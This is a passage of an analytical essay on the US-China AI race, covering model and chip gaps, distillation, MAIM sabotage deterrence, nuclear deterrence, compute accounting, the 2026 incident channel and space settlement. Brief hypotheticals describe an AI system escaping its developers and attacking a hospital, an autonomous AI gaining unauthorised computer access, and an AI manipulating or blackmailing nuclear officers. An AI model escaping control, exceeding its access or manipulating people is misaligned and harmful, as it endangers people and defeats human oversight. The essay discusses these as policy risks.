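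Neither result measures the whole gap between the United States and China. Epoch compared open models with closed ones, but some American companies publish open models, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. AISI tested only two Chinese models, and warns that its hacking results can't support conclusions about other abilities.

Direct comparisons between the countries give somewhat longer lags. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best model has always been American since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields in spring 2026 and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. The two estimates differ mainly because CAISI used different tests, including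 some that DeepSeek had not reported and whose questions were not public.

One popular figure makes the gap look far smaller than it is. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, cites Stanford University's AI Index as showing that the top American model was only 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese model in March 2026. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), this figure comes from a ranking in which people choose between two models' answers, and the scores were 1,503 and 1,464. These scores have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. By the usual formula, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This is some evidence of how pleasant the two models are to use, but little evidence of whether either could do a month of research.

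The lag may have grown again since the summer. In April 2026, American companies released models with unusually large gains in hacking ability, and AISI warned that Chinese models might take longer than before to match them. In July, the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of exploiting flaws in a web browser, it gained full control in none of 41 cases, while the best American models did so in about 20. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models were six to seven months behind on hacking.

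In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the general gap between American and Chinese models might reach nine months. The article doesn't explain how it got this number, which is best treated as an informed guess. It also reports that the leading American model scored 65 on one widely used index and the leading Chinese model scored 47, though a recent change in the index's method slightly disadvantaged Chinese models.

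### Chips, computing power and energy

China is much further behind in hardware than in models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. The gap in computing power is smaller than the gap in production because China buys, smuggles and rents foreign chips. The paper projects that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

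Renting is the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to Nvidia's best chips. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling them these chips but let them rent the chips in other countries. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

80,000 Hours reports that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. Its actual lag on the same measure is about six and a half months.

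The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that "distillation" closes roughly half of the 13-month gap. In distillation, a company asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. The two figures are consistent, because if a 16-fold advantage (four doublings) gives a 13-month lead, half that lead corresponds to two doublings, or a factor of four.

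AI companies disagree about how much distillation happens. The American company Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's models in three months. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. In a post about AI leadership in 2028, it argues for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would hold back its competitors.

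Both channels now seem to be narrowing. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, that Zhipu has allegedly delayed new models for lack of chips, and that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation. If these measures brought the lag back to 13 months, and ability kept doubling every four months, the American lead would grow from about threefold to more than ninefold.

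China can't quickly replace the foreign chips with its own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Chinese AI companies are also short of money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at more than ten times that of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

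China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doesn't expect this advantage to decide the race by 2027 or 2028, because a country needs the electricity only once it has chips to run. The group thinks China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s, because it would have had time by then to build its own chip industry. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country, according to MeriTalk, and robots would matter a great deal in a contest to expand physical production.

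### From better models to a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom, as quoted by Forethought, calls a lead decisive if its holder has advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The United States has had the best AI models since at least 2023 but can't dominate China. Several things would have to happen before a lead in models became decisive.

The leader would first need enough chips and electricity to run its models on a vast scale, since even an excellent model won't transform an economy if it can do the work of only a few thousand people. The United States is well placed to do this.

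The leading AI power would still have to turn its models' work into factories, robots and power stations, which grow much more slowly than software improves. Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, a four-month head start would give the leader only 26% more capital than an otherwise equal rival, even if it put the leader's models ahead by a factor of 16.

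A single company could find it very hard to outgrow the rest of the world. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Forethought calculates that a company that had acquired $1 trillion of it, with nine months before its rivals caught up in AI, would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else. Forethought considers this unlikely but not absurd. It has since become somewhat less sceptical, because AI might already be well beyond human level by the time the company started building.

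The leading power would still have to turn its wealth into military superiority. North Korea deters attack despite its tiny economy, and a country with 99% of world output might be unable to conquer one that could destroy its cities. The leader would need reliable defences against nuclear missiles, or some way to disable them before launch. Weaker AI can also do serious damage. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model months behind the leading models, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received them, for about $1,000 each.

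Even economic dominance might be temporary. Forethought points out that a leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and its rivals could then catch up. Its lead would become permanent only if it had by then taken resources they could not match, most obviously those in space.

Growth would also give rivals time to react. Suppose a country starts with 60% of world output and doubles its output every year, while its rivals don't grow at all. It would still need about six years to reach 99%, and its rivals could see what was happening for most of that time.

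## Could rivals stop a leading AI power in time?

Rivals that saw one country outgrowing them might attack it while they still could. This is the commitment problem described earlier, but with more at stake. A state that expected to be subordinate forever might accept a far greater risk of war than one facing an ordinary decline.

Some people drew this conclusion when nuclear weapons were new. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). Neither attack happened, both countries built the bomb, and the United States then relied on deterring them.

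A state that lost a race to AGI might not be able to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the first state to build AGI dominates everyone else if it controls the AGI, and everyone suffers if it loses control. In this model, a state that holds back is exposed to both outcomes and can't retaliate afterwards, so the threat of retaliation can't restrain the leader. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything.

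Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, rejects that assumption in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to emerge through many small steps and much sooner in some fields than in others. Even brilliant discoveries would take years to test and manufacture, so no single moment would give one side total dominance or the other a clear reason to strike. He adds that neither the American nor the Chinese government currently seems to fear a sudden defeat. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

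Those beliefs could change quickly and could be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore disagree about which was stronger, and both might enter a war expecting to win.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals' readiness to attack could help keep the peace, according to a March 2025 proposal by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under this proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would not bid for AI dominance because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

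MAIM is mainly meant to deter what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. It is not meant to deter ordinary AI development. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A rival six months behind would then lack about five years' worth of progress at the old rate. The rival would have reason to fear the project whether the leader kept control of the resulting AI or lost it.

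The threatened responses form a ladder:

1. Espionage, to find out what a rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage that slows the project.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to assets unconnected with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. For the threat to work, though, four conditions have to hold.

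- **Visibility.** Each state must know roughly what its rivals are building. Spies could provide this at first, and inspectors later. The inspectors might themselves be AI systems that reported only whether a site was complying and revealed none of its secrets.
- **A recognisable threshold.** Governments must be able to tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs chatbots.
- **Credible threats.** AI projects must remain vulnerable. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences so that each could still hit the other, and Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify data centres.
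- **Controlled escalation.** Both sides must know the ladder, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. States should also build data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from extremist groups.

They argue that a state would struggle to protect its project even if it tried. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A rival could interfere during construction or threaten something else.

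### Could rivals recognise a bid for dominance?

Rivals can count chips and data centres fairly easily, but the counts are an unreliable guide to AI progress. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers had needed far less hardware than American companies. A similar advance in automated research might leave nothing for satellites to photograph. Arnold adds that many companies work on advanced AI, often at several sites, and that a state close to success would have a strong incentive to lie about it.

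A government that missed a rival's bid for dominance might end up under its control, while one that imagined a bid might start a war. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is making a real bid, and that intelligence agencies detect nine out of ten real bids but also raise a false alarm in one out of ten other years. Only about 16% of their alarms would be real, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a harmless project. Its rival, knowing this, might strike first.

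The threshold for intervening is also unclear. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify a war. Most people would regard a missile strike on a data centre as an act of aggression, but they do not regard training an AI model as one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a threshold needn't be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a national blackout would be obvious to everyone, while research could be automated gradually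 and in private. Their better point is that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The question is then whether open threats of sabotage would make governments more willing to accept inspections or more anxious to hide their work.

### Would the threat of sabotage be enough?

Suppose that a successful bid for dominance would be worth 100 to a government, that the attempt takes resources worth 20, and that rivals have a chance *s* of destroying the project. The government can expect 100(1 − *s*) − 20, which is positive only if *s* is below 80%, so the threat of sabotage alone would deter it only if sabotage was very likely to work. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, including Mazarr, made much the same objection, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it. If successful sabotage also brought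 a punishment that set the government back by 100, the chance of success needed to deter it would fall to 40%. The most severe threats are therefore important, but they are also the hardest to believe.

Mazarr doubts that either superpower could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. The victim could also deter the attack. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer a risk of American dominance to a risk of nuclear war. A rival could also steal the leader's model, which would narrow the gap without destroying anything.

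Hendrycks and Khoja answer the point about rebuilding only indirectly. They say the supply chains for advanced chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years, and that rivals could respond with increasingly severe attacks to a project that continued despite earlier ones. They also think MAIM would be useful against a state that could not be deterred, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research and would reveal its intentions by refusing inspections. On the comparison with nuclear deterrence, they say MAIM requires neither a surviving retaliatory force nor proof of who carried out an attack, because it works by stopping a project before it is completed.

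Mazarr objects to MAIM because it would leave each side's project open to attack, so both would have reason to strike early or finish quickly. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to absorb an attack and hit back, which made striking first pointless. In place of MAIM, he proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each disperse, hide and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's new weapons, so that the United States can avoid disaster whatever course the race takes.

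The two sides thus give opposite advice about hardening data centres. If AI progress is gradual, hardening removes a temptation to attack and does little harm to security, since no state is about to dominate the others. But if one state could pull far ahead within months, hardening would also protect its bid for dominance. A state can't easily follow both policies, and it would have to choose before it knew how fast AI would improve.

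MAIM may also become more dangerous with time. In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better surveillance and computer security could defeat covert sabotage and cyberattacks. States would then have only missile strikes to threaten. An attack on a large, visible project could still plausibly delay it by a year or two, but the critics are probably right that it couldn't reliably stop a rich and determined state.

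### Would nuclear weapons protect a weaker state?

Several states already have another means of resisting an AI leader, which is nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let anyone safely invade a nuclear-armed country. The defender needs only enough surviving weapons to destroy some of the attacker's cities. To remove that threat, the leader would have to find the weapons, intercept them or prevent the order to fire them.

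Submarines are hard to find because radio waves and light travel poorly through seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a "transparent ocean" in which AI reveals where nuclear submarines are. AI could help pick out a faint signal from many sensors, but it can't recover a sound that never reached them, and the defender can make its boats quieter or send out decoys. A small fleet is more exposed than a large one. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine at sea, so an attacker might need to find only that one and could hit the rest in port.

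Mobile launchers are easier to see but move around on land. AI could search satellite images far faster than human analysts, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it might locate every launcher. Fearon replies that a commander can choose between plans by tossing a coin, and no computer could predict the result without impossibly detailed information. But a satellite network that watched a launcher continuously could track it without predicting its route. The defender would then have to rely on tunnels, decoys and attacks on the satellites.

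Missile defence has disappointed its supporters for decades. The Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan announced in 1983, never produced the shield he wanted. AI might improve tracking and interception, but Fearon stresses that nobody could test such a large system under real conditions. A country facing a good defence could also use weapons that don't arrive by missile.

If the leader has already destroyed most of a rival's arsenal on the ground, however, its defence only has to stop the missiles that are left. The table shows the chance that no warhead gets through from a force of 100 launchers, each with one single-warhead missile, if every success or failure is independent.

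| Launchers destroyed first | Remaining missiles intercepted | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 37% |
| 0% | 99% | 37% |
| 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% |

A superb first strike or a superb defence would not be enough alone, but the two together could be. Considering AI's effects on each separately therefore understates the danger. The calculation also overstates the attacker's chances, because failures would not be independent. A decoy that fooled one sensor would probably fool hundreds.

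The leader might instead attack the command system, so that surviving weapons never received an order. Fearon suggests disconnecting that system from outside networks. Isolation helps but can fail. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges even though their control systems were isolated from the internet. Fearon also considers an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the officers themselves. He admits he doesn't know what could be done about that, though a country whose leaders were controlled this way would have lost its self-government as well as its deterrent.

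A weaker state could respond by automating the decision to launch. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think that states losing ground might be especially tempted to do this. Automation could preserve the threat of retaliation even if the leaders were killed or cut off, but it would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike pays. If the strike has a chance π of disarming the victim, failure costs the attacker *D*, and the attempt itself costs *I*, then the prize must be worth at least

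*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the prize must be worth 9,100 when the strike has a 10% chance of success, 1,020 when the chance is 50%, and 122 when it is 90%. AI could therefore make war much more attractive without making victory certain, particularly if the prize were permanent dominance.

The attacker would have to know π, though, and Fearon's argument is most persuasive on this point. A disarming strike can be tried only once, so even a superintelligent adviser would have no real data from which to estimate its chance of success. The leading state would have to rely on a simulation, and it could lose cities if the simulation was wrong. The weaker state cannot test its defences either, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to launch in a crisis. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume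 by Kreps and colleagues, also warns that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whatever it can really do.

A large and varied nuclear arsenal would probably protect its owner from invasion well into the AI transition, if the owner kept improving it. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, and several of those have small arsenals. States without a large and varied arsenal would depend on allies or on the leading power's restraint.

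### Limits on computing power

Governments might avoid these dangers if they could agree to limit AI directly. Traditional arms control would be difficult because the same chips and models serve civilian and military purposes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that monitoring would reveal too many economic and military secrets. They suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by giving it separate hardware. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and other profitable markets. Separating military from civilian AI would help inspectors identify weapons, but would do less to limit a civilian project that could automate research.

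In the same volume, Miles Brundage proposes accounting for computing power. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, and the supply chain is concentrated enough for governments to learn where the most advanced chips are. Inspectors could then check whether a country's declared uses account for nearly all its capacity. He calls the unexplained capacity "dark compute" and wants to keep it acceptably small.

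The more unequal the parties are, the more a small percentage of the leader's computing power matters to its rivals. On the estimate given earlier, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If inspectors accounted for 94% of the American total, the remaining 6% would almost equal China's total. A rule based on percentages might therefore satisfy the leader at a level far too low to reassure anyone else.

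Brundage would enforce the standards by limiting new chips to countries that comply. A country that broke the rules could face a chip cutoff, sanctions or, in the most dangerous cases, military action. Some chips might have remote off-switches. At present these measures would mostly strengthen the United States, which designs most of the advanced chips China uses. A leader that could switch off its rivals' computers without facing the same threat would be closer to a monopoly.

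Joint control would avoid that imbalance. Hendrycks and colleagues mention off-switches that rivals would hold together and an international consortium that would lead AI development. They compare the consortium to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the consortium has attracted little interest from policymakers. Countries might accept a joint off-switch for a few research centres, but once AI ran a country's factories and army, giving a rival the power to stop it would be almost as dangerous as surrendering.

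Slower development might not be safer, either. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far rivals have got. She thinks faster and more open progress could reduce miscalculation, but Brundage thinks speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Verified limits would address both concerns, but an agreement that slowed research without making it easier to observe would not address Kreps's.

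### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China took a first step at a summit in Washington in September 2026. According to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ slightly. The American text uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to AI. Both texts include a promise of another exchange, by November in the American version and in November in the Chinese one.

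Neither text limits what either country may build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the channel had no start date, and the governments had not specified which incidents it would cover or what information they would share.

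The usefulness of the planned US-China AI incident channel will depend on those details. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one country might notify the other if an autonomous AI system gained unauthorised access to computers there. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

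In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue had begun its work and the two countries were setting up the alert channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

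The channel could prevent an accident from starting a war. If an American AI system escaped its developers and attacked a Chinese hospital, a prompt call might convince Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel would do little to stop a deliberate bid for dominance, because the government making the bid would have no reason to report it.

### How long could a balance last?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the MAIM standoff is "not meant to persist for decades", and Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for "some years" while states build something easier to verify. Even if MAIM had a 95% chance of preventing a successful bid each year, it would have a 60% chance of preventing one for a decade and less than a 1% chance for a century.

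They hope the standoff will end in a slow, jointly supervised recursion with shared benefits. That could prevent any one country from dominating, but the participants would together control the world's most powerful technology. Unless each kept the means to resist the others, joint supervision could become a global monopoly held by a coalition.

Wildeford and Delaney raise the opposite worry, that successful deterrence would preserve today's balance of power and give up a chance to make the world more democratic. A standoff of a few years is unlikely to make that balance permanent by itself, but it could affect which regimes are still strong enough to demand a place in a later settlement. An enforceable treaty might then protect those regimes indefinitely.

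Rivals could also recover after losing the race. A RAND analysis suggests that a country better able to withstand AI accidents and disruption might eventually overtake the winner. This is plausible if the winner's lead is modest or its systems fail. Resilience would not help a country that had already lost the freedom to build competing AI.

Sabotage and incident channels therefore seem more likely to delay a monopoly than to prevent one. Nuclear weapons could preserve a few independent states for much longer, but they are poorly suited to stopping a leader that keeps growing. A government can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation if foreign troops approach its capital, but the threat is much less credible if a rival has only built another thousand factories, because carrying it out would mean accepting its own destruction.

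## Would settling space restore competition or end it?

On Earth, a power that outgrows its rivals eventually runs short of energy and raw materials, and the rivals can then catch up. Space would postpone that limit for whoever got there first. But settlers would be years of travel from any government, so new rivals might appear as the old ones fell behind. The balance between these effects changes with distance. One power might take almost everything within the solar system, and at the scale of galaxies the last possible competitors would be aliens.

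### Who gets the Sun's energy?

MacAskill points out in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on Earth. That sunlight carries several thousand times the energy humanity uses. Collectors that caught a millionth of the Sun's output would therefore supply about a thousand times as much energy as all the sunlight on Earth.

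Nobody uses these space resources now, so a country or company could take them without taking anything from its rivals. MacAskill argues that whoever did so could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent material superiority, and dominate the others without a war.

The method would be the self-reinforcing growth described earlier, but in space. Machines would mine an asteroid or a small planet and use the material to build solar collectors and more machines. Suppose a follower starts *L* years after the leader with the same equipment, and both double what they hold every *D* years until nothing is left to take. The leader ends up with 2^(*L*/*D*) times as much as the follower. The table gives the leader's final share.

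| Head start | Doubling every 5 years | Every year | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 51% | 56% | 72% |
| 1 year | 53% | 67% | 94% |
| 3 years | 60% | 89% | 99.98% |

The leader's share could be final, because the follower would eventually match its technology but find the material already in use.

All this assumes machines that can build copies of themselves from raw rock, which nobody has built. MacAskill himself says that the governments and companies concerned don't discuss the subject seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years.

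A rival could respond by launching its own machines, but the table suggests it would have to act quickly. It could also threaten to destroy the leader's machines. This would be more believable than a threat to bomb cities over a few new factories, since attacking uncrewed machines would kill nobody. Large, thin collectors on predictable orbits would also be hard to protect. But the leader could retaliate on Earth, and the rival's chance of stopping the leader would shrink each time the leader's machines doubled.

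### Could a treaty hold the leader back?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body. It is much less clear about whether a company may keep what it digs up there. A 2015 American law allows citizens to own the resources they extract, and the Artemis Accords, non-binding agreements the United States has signed with partners since 2020, reflect a similar view.

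MacAskill suggests several ways to tighten the rules. Countries could ban the use of certain types or quantities of space resources, or require international approval before anyone used them. New laws could prohibit travel beyond the solar system without an international agreement. A restriction could also take effect only when needed, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

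That last threshold might leave governments little time to act. Growing from 1% of the size of the Earth's economy to 100% takes fewer than seven doublings. At one doubling a year, governments would have more than six years, but at one every three months, only about 20 months. A country can also leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice.

Governments may be more willing to sign a temporary agreement. MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a precedent. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later and took another four. He thinks space resources suit this approach because nobody yet knows how best to divide them.

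If everyone left the resources of space alone, the world economy would stop growing at perhaps a billionth of the size it could otherwise reach. A temporary agreement to do so could therefore greatly slow a race, but a country that expected to win would be tempted to break it. Without enforcement, the agreement would probably fail, so the parties would need either the ability to destroy one another's machines or an agreement enforced by AGI.

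### Would distant colonies stay loyal?

A radio message takes 4.2 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, so a government on Earth would wait about eight and a half years for a reply. If a colony there revolted, ships sent at half the speed of light would arrive nearly 13 years after the revolt began. For a colony 1,000 light years away, the delay would be 3,000 years.

A government can keep control of a distant colony even when communication is slow. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries, although officials in Manila could wait two years for Madrid to answer a letter. But the colony depended on silver shipped from Mexico, and many of its officials expected to go home. A colony around another star would need its own energy and industry, and people born there might never see Earth.

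Several writers expect space colonies to grow apart and compete. Hanson's 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* models settlers who spread from star to star. The colonies that send out the most successful ships start most of the later colonies, so selection eventually determines how people at the frontier behave, whatever the first settlers wanted. Small differences in speed could matter a great deal. A ship averaging 51% of the speed of light would reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, about 98,000 years before one averaging 50%.

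Deudney, the realist who wants to divide control of nuclear weapons, warns in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would create new rivalries and new means of destruction, such as redirected asteroids. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that colonies would come to differ in biology as well as politics, and that no central authority could keep the peace across such distances. Each colony would then have reason to fear the others and strike first. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied that settling space is still humanity's only long-term option. Both could be right, since scattering might let a species survive even if many of its colonies were at war. Torres's argument is weaker on motive, because colonies light years apart would have little to gain from fighting while nearby stars were still unsettled, although fear alone has sometimes started wars.

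In Forethought's report on lock-in, Finnveden and colleagues argue that colonies need not diverge. If each expedition carries AI systems with stable values, every colony can keep its original values without supervision. Two colonies that met after a long separation might have developed different methods, but they could settle these differences by a procedure that both had preserved since before they left. MacAskill adds in Forethought's essay on path-dependence that the first machines to arrive could build radio telescopes to receive further instructions from home.

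How well this works depends on how often a new colony's values change. Suppose settling a distant region takes 1,000 steps, with each colony founding the next. If each founding has a one in 1,000 chance of changing the colony's values, only about 37% of the colonies at the far end will still have the original ones. If the chance is one in a million, 99.9% will.

Competition could start again even if only a tiny fraction of colonies failed to keep the original values. If each of 100 billion colonies had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 100,000 would have different values, and if one of these expanded faster than the rest, its descendants could take much of the unclaimed space. The loyal colonies could prevent this by travelling as fast as technology allowed, so that no rival could expand faster. They could postpone their other aims until they had claimed the territory, so those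 aims need not slow them down much. Hanson's selection effect is therefore most worrying if expansion begins before ships have reached their best possible speed, or if groups with different values all set out at the start.

A government that wanted only to outlive the Earth could avoid most of these problems. Finnveden and colleagues note that it could settle a few neighbouring star systems and stay in contact with all of them, though this would leave everything else unclaimed.

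### How quickly could settlers spread?

In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that a few hours of the Sun's output could power a project to settle every galaxy within reach. They proposed to collect the energy with a swarm of solar collectors made from the planet Mercury, and to send small self-copying machines instead of people. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small craft to every star in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it.

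A simple calculation gives similar results. At a fraction β of the speed of light *c*, a craft of mass *m* has a kinetic energy of

(1/√(1 − β²) − 1)*mc*².

Light leaving the Earth now could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. The universe is expanding, so a slower craft can reach fewer of them. A craft that keeps up a steady fraction β of the speed of light gets β times as far as light does, and so reaches a fraction β³ of the galaxies. The table assumes one ten-kilogram craft for each of those galaxies and for each of the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars, with no energy wasted. The last column adds the fuel a rocket would need to stop if its exhaust left at half the speed of light.

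| Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Solar output needed to launch | With fuel for braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 36 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 10 billion | 3 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 19 billion | 27 minutes | 4 days |

Real launches would waste much of the energy, and ships travelling for millions of years would have to repair themselves and survive collisions with dust. Even if these problems multiplied the energy needed many times, the total could still be small compared with what the Sun produces in a year.

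A power still confined to the Earth could not come close to supplying this energy. At humanity's present rate of energy use, the 99% launches would take about a billion years, even without fuel for braking. A power that had captured a thousandth of the Sun's output could supply the same energy in 19 days. Whoever won control of the solar system would therefore have an enormous advantage in competing for everything outside it.

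The energy needed for a launch also affects whether a government could stop potential rivals from leaving, as the dominant institution described by Finnveden and colleagues might have to do. Accelerating a ten-kilogram craft to 99% of the speed of light takes as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in 173 years, so the launch would be hard to hide. Reaching 1% of the speed of light would be easier to hide because it takes only about twelve and a half hours of the station's output, but the craft would then need 424 years to reach Proxima Centauri. If the government noticed within four centuries, it could send a faster ship that would arrive first.

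A ruler would need this control most before its own ships had claimed the surrounding space. Finnveden and colleagues think unauthorised travel would probably stop being a danger once the institution controlled all accessible resources, because fugitives would have nowhere to build.

### Is it easier to attack a star system or to defend it?

MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that first receive them could keep them indefinitely. He doesn't try to show that defence would be that much easier, and the physics gives some support to each side of that question.

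An attacker doesn't have to slow down to destroy something. A one-tonne projectile at 99% of the speed of light carries about 130,000 megatons of energy, far more than all the world's nuclear weapons, and a planet can't be moved out of the way. The projectile would also arrive soon after the light from its launch. If it were launched from Proxima Centauri, a defender on Earth who saw the launch would have four years' warning at half the speed of light, but only 16 days at 99%.

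A beam of light would give no warning. An infrared beam sent from Proxima Centauri by an array of mirrors 1,000 kilometres wide would be only about 100 kilometres wide when it reached the Sun. The attacker would have to aim using light that was already 4.2 years old, and the beam would take another 4.2 years to arrive. The attacker could still hit a planet despite this delay, but it would be very hard to hit a habitat that changed course at random during those 8.4 years.

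The defender could therefore survive by scattering its population and machines among many moving habitats. It would also have a star's energy close at hand, while an invader would have to bring everything across light years and then brake. An invader's speed would also make it vulnerable to dust. A one-milligram grain would hit a ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light with the energy of about 130 tonnes of TNT, so defenders might be able to block likely routes with clouds of fine material.

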